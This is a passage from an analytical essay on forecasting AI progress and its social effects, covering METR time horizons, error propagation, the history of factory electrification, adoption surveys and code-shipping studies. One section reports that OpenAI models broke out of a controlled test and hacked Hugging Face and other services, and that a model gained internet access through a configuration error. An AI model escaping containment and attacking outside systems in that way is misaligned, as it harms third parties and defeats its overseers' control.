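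To measure these horizons, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. The horizon has doubled about every 207 days over the whole series, every 131 days for models released since 2023, and every 89 days for models released since 2024. The best models at the end of 2025 had a horizon of about five hours. Reaching one working month, or 167 hours, would take 5.1 more doublings, which is 2.9, 1.8 or 1.2 years at these three rates. The longest wait is more than double the shortest, but the difference is only 1.7 years, far less than the decades that separated forecasts based on the brain.

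Ho and colleagues' scale gives similar results. Their capability scores account for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, and their trend implies that horizons double every four to five months. They extend the trend to forecast a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide because an error of only 0.3 units of capability changes the horizon threefold.

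The newest measurements are close to METR's upper limit. In May 2026, its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The increase from about five hours to 16 is 1.7 doublings, and less than half a year separated the two models, so the result is consistent with the faster trends. But the existing tasks can't be used to confirm a horizon of 167 hours, which is about ten times the longest they can reliably measure.

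Another limitation is that a model with a five-hour horizon fails half of five-hour tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models complete tasks of about 30 minutes 80 percent of the time. That length is roughly a tenth of the 50 percent horizon of the best models at the end of 2025. At a doubling time of 131 days, a horizon takes about 14 months to grow tenfold.

Passing a test is also easier than doing the job. METR found in March 2026 that roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. If the same were true of METR's own tasks, a 50 percent success rate would mean usable work only about a quarter of the time. The growth rate could still be correct if the usable share of passing work stayed constant, but the models would become useful later.

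Errors in METR's statistics matter less. In March 2026 it published an analysis of its modelling assumptions and a correction that lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20 percent reduction delays a forecast by about six weeks.

A forecaster who extrapolates the trend in task horizons still has to decide what length of task amounts to the capability. If automating a programmer's job requires a horizon of a working year, or about 2,000 hours, instead of a month, that adds 3.6 doublings, or between 0.9 and two years. She must also decide whether the trend will hold. The AI Futures Project says that shortages of chips, money or energy could slow it, and that AI could speed it up by doing more of the research.

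These judgements can outweigh the data. The AI Futures Project's earlier model gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for a "superhuman coder", while its December 2025 model gave medians around 2032. The project attributes most of the change to a different treatment of how AI speeds up research, not to new measurements. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a simplified version with eight parameters, which predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032. The two dates are not independent, because Kwa based his model on the project's.

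## Does technical capability predict social effects?

An AI system that can do a programmer's job has no effect on wages or software prices until people use it. A forecast that starts from computation therefore depends on three steps, each of which adds its own error. More computation has to produce more capable systems, people and firms have to adopt them, and adoption has to change something outside the computer industry, such as productivity, employment or politics.

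### How the errors combine

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict how much programming AI will do in ten years. She multiplies three estimates: the computation available, the work AI could do per unit of computation, and the share of that work that firms will give it. The estimates are typically wrong by factors of 2, 3 and 3. If the errors are independent, their squares add on a logarithmic scale. The natural logarithms of 2 and 3 are about 0.69 and 1.10, so the combined error is √(0.69² + 1.10² + 1.10²), or about 1.70, which is a factor of about 5.5.

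Even if the forecaster knew the future amount of computation exactly, her typical error would fall only from a factor of 5.5 to a factor of 4.7. Without that knowledge, also predicting programmers' wages, with another independent error of a factor of 3, would raise her typical error from a factor of 5.5 to a factor of 7.6.

The combined error can be larger if the individual errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the first three errors combine to a factor of about 11, and with perfect correlation they combine to a factor of 18 (2 × 3 × 3). Some correlation is likely, because an enthusiast may overestimate investment, technical progress and adoption together, and a recession could both cut chip purchases and make firms postpone new projects.

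The multiplication also assumes that effects grow in proportion to adoption, which was not true of electricity.

### How factories adopted electricity

In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990). Their share took about two more decades to reach half. Devine (1983) puts it at about 78 percent in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

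*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the delay in gains from electrification mainly to the cost of replacing factories that still worked. A steam engine drove a whole building of machines through heavy overhead shafts and belts, and many owners who bought electric motors attached each one to a section of the old shafting. The large gains came when firms gave every machine its own motor. They could then remove the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the rest. This usually required a new factory, and many firms built one only in the 1920s, when conditions favoured investment.

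For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1 percent a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Over the next decade, it grew more than 5 percent a year faster. Electricity's share of factory power rose roughly tenfold in the 20 years before 1919, to just over 50 percent, but only to nearly 80 percent in the decade after. A forecaster in 1919 who estimated the effect of electrification from the previous 20 years would have expected it to add almost nothing to productivity growth over the next ten.

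David and Wright credit changes in the labour market as well as electricity. The First World War and the immigration laws of 1920 and 1924 ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers had a new reason to use labour efficiently just as electric factories made that easier. A forecaster in 1900 would have had to foresee the war and the immigration laws to predict when the productivity surge would come.

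The analogy explains a delay better than it predicts when the delay will end. David and Wright saw signs in 1999 that computers would bring faster productivity growth. American productivity growth did pick up around then, but it slowed again in the mid-2000s. A new technology that has had little measurable effect so far may or may not produce a surge later.

### The argument that AI will spread slowly

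The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual, even if capabilities continue to improve rapidly. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), divides the path from invention to impact into four stages: developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, users learn to work with the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Better models directly speed up only the first stage. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious.

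They also object to equating access with use. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, about 12 percent reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan notes that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Work hours are more comparable than user counts to electricity's share of factory power, and by that measure AI was roughly where electric motors had been in 1899.

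This position is hard to score because Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis almost tautological and, apart from expecting 2027 to look much like 2025, decline to describe particular years. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The history of electricity partly supports her, since its effects began slowly but later sped up.

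### The argument that AI is spreading unusually fast

A firm can start using AI without replacing its buildings, and anyone with a browser can try a new model on the day of its release. ChatGPT had about 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of these were curious early adopters, and that the number had grown to only about 200 million a year later. It kept growing after that. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about his 2021 narrative, which predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots by 2026. He said that billions already did, but gave no source.

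Payments are better evidence of use than sign-ups. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from just over $2 billion at the end of 2023 to about $20 billion at the end of 2025, about 3.2-fold a year. Public code changes credited to AI tools are rising even faster. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted 16.46 million in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. One product, Claude Code, accounted for 87 percent of them, so the count depends heavily on how that product labels its work. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) avoided relying on labels by training a classifier to recognise AI-written code. It estimates that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States.

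Surveys of workers show much higher AI use than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of people surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work. But only 18 percent of firms said they used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026, according to the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Part of the gap arises because most firms are small, and small firms use AI less. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the share to 32 percent. Employers probably also leave some of their employees' chatbot use out of their answers.

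### Forecasting adoption from what firms plan

Firms have predicted their own adoption well over short periods. Early in 2025, about 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June use was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In the following winter's survey, 22 percent expected to use it within six months. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows use between 17 and 20 percent from December to early May, and by July the survey's figure was about 22 percent.

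In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function, which covers more uses. Anyone who joined the old answers to the new ones as a single series would see a jump in adoption that came partly from the change in wording.

Eight months of consistent data are a weak basis for forecasting the next decade. Suppose a forecaster extends the eight-month rise from 18 to 22 percent to estimate when 80 percent of firms will use AI. Exponential, linear and S-shaped curves all fit those two points but give different answers. If the share keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it reaches 80 percent in a little over four years. If it gains the same number of points each year, it takes nearly ten. An S-shaped curve gives about seven.

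Adoption has also grown much more slowly than capability. The share of firms using AI grew 1.2-fold in eight months. AI's task horizon grows about 3.6-fold in that time if it doubles every 131 days, as METR found for models released since 2023.

### From code written to software used

Programming is the best place to measure the later links, because developers record each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, since people who seemed not to be using AI at the same time might have been using it privately. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

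| Stage | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A forecast that releases would rise as much as commits would have been too high by a factor of about two, and one based on lines of code by a factor of 13.

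Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline along the table to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, where zero would mean that one cannot replace the other at all. A simple version of their model shows what this implies. Let *A* be AI's output, *H* human effort, and give them equal weight:

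output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* and *H* both start at 1, doubling *A* raises output by 21 percent. Multiplying *A* by ten raises output by 26 percent, and beyond that, more capability of the same kind would add almost nothing, however large the increase. An AI that also took over the reviewing would remove this limit, so a small technical advance at the right stage could have a much larger effect than the large advances before it.

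Reaching users is a further obstacle. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications overall since mid-2025 on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge, although SourceForge changed little. Total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four. The new applications may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and it is unclear from the data which explanation is correct. The study excludes software that companies write for themselves, where the gains could be larger.

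Other evidence on the early stages is mixed. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and ran the same test on coding tools without AI, but they could not assign the tools at random. A randomised trial they cite found that AI agents made experienced developers 19 percent less productive in 2025. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no reliable lasting rise in commits across whole open-source projects after they adopted AI. These results may be compatible, since a developer with AI tools works on more projects and may not add much to any one of them.

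### How social effects change the growth of computation

Adoption also affects computation, because customers' payments help fund the next round of computing. OpenAI's revenue has grown 3.2-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold yearly growth in training costs that Epoch AI reports. If revenue growth fell to 1.5-fold while costs kept growing 3.5-fold, a training run would cost about 13 times as much relative to revenue after three years. Investors might pay for that for a while, but anyone who forecasts computation without considering adoption is assuming that investors will cover the gap.

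Regulation can speed a technology up as well as slow it down. American factories got cheap electricity after 1914 partly because utilities were by then largely free of regulation by individual towns and could build regional networks. A forecaster could not have predicted this regulatory change from the trend in generating capacity in the 1890s.

Accidents changed AI training directly in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) recounts. The company responded with several pauses of different scope:

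- OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Smaller-scale training and evaluations then continued.
- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold after that.
- In September it paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The incident took place on 20 September, so this pause lasted at most 11 days.

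Delays this short hardly affect a long-range forecast. Training compute that grows fivefold a year grows about 6 percent in two weeks, far less than the uncertainty in the growth rate. A year-long pause would leave compute at a fifth of the forecast level. The pauses applied to training, so OpenAI could keep acquiring chips during them.

Forecasters could not have predicted these interruptions from a trend curve, and company policy was not a dependable guide either. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled back that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A forecast made in January that relied on the promise would have needed revision a month later. In August, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because of the model's cyber capabilities,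 which Axios said might be the first such decision by a leading AI company.

### What a narrative can add

A narrative can include the people who decide whether to adopt a technology. A planner writing a story about electric factories in 1900 would have had to explain why an owner would scrap a working steam plant, and might have realised that most owners would wait until they needed a new building.

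Writing a story can also lead a forecaster to questions that no one has asked yet. This partly answers Kay and King's objection that forecasters can only assign probabilities to outcomes they have thought of. Kokotajlo told Collier that he began to consider how chatbots would describe themselves, and what people would come to believe chatbots want, only when his story reached the point where these questions mattered. He recommends using narratives alongside ordinary probability forecasts.

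There is much less evidence that narratives predict social effects accurately. Kokotajlo's 2021 narrative did worse on society than on technology, as did the forecasters Wise studied and the story in *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say the social ones mostly did not even point in the right direction.

The internet did not divide as Kokotajlo expected, and he attributes this to a change in how technology companies behaved. In 2021 they seemed to him to be using their moderation rules to favour the political left. He assumed that they would keep doing so with better AI and that their opponents would respond by building separate platforms. Instead, many companies stopped, and some began to support Donald Trump. His story therefore also depended on extrapolating a trend, but from a few years of politics and without a quantity to measure. He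 adds that AI's effect on public opinion could still be as large as he predicted, because the people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results. If so, nobody can grade that prediction properly.

He did better on adoption than on its consequences. A forecast of "no change" would have been more accurate than his on the divided internet but missed the spread of chatbots. Another narrative, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted human-level AI by 2027, has a similar record so far. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates the essay's predictions about capabilities, the pace of scaling and capital spending as on track. The essay's one clear failure was its claim that openly available models would fade. That claim depended on what companies would choose to give away, and the essay's account of international rivalry relied on it.
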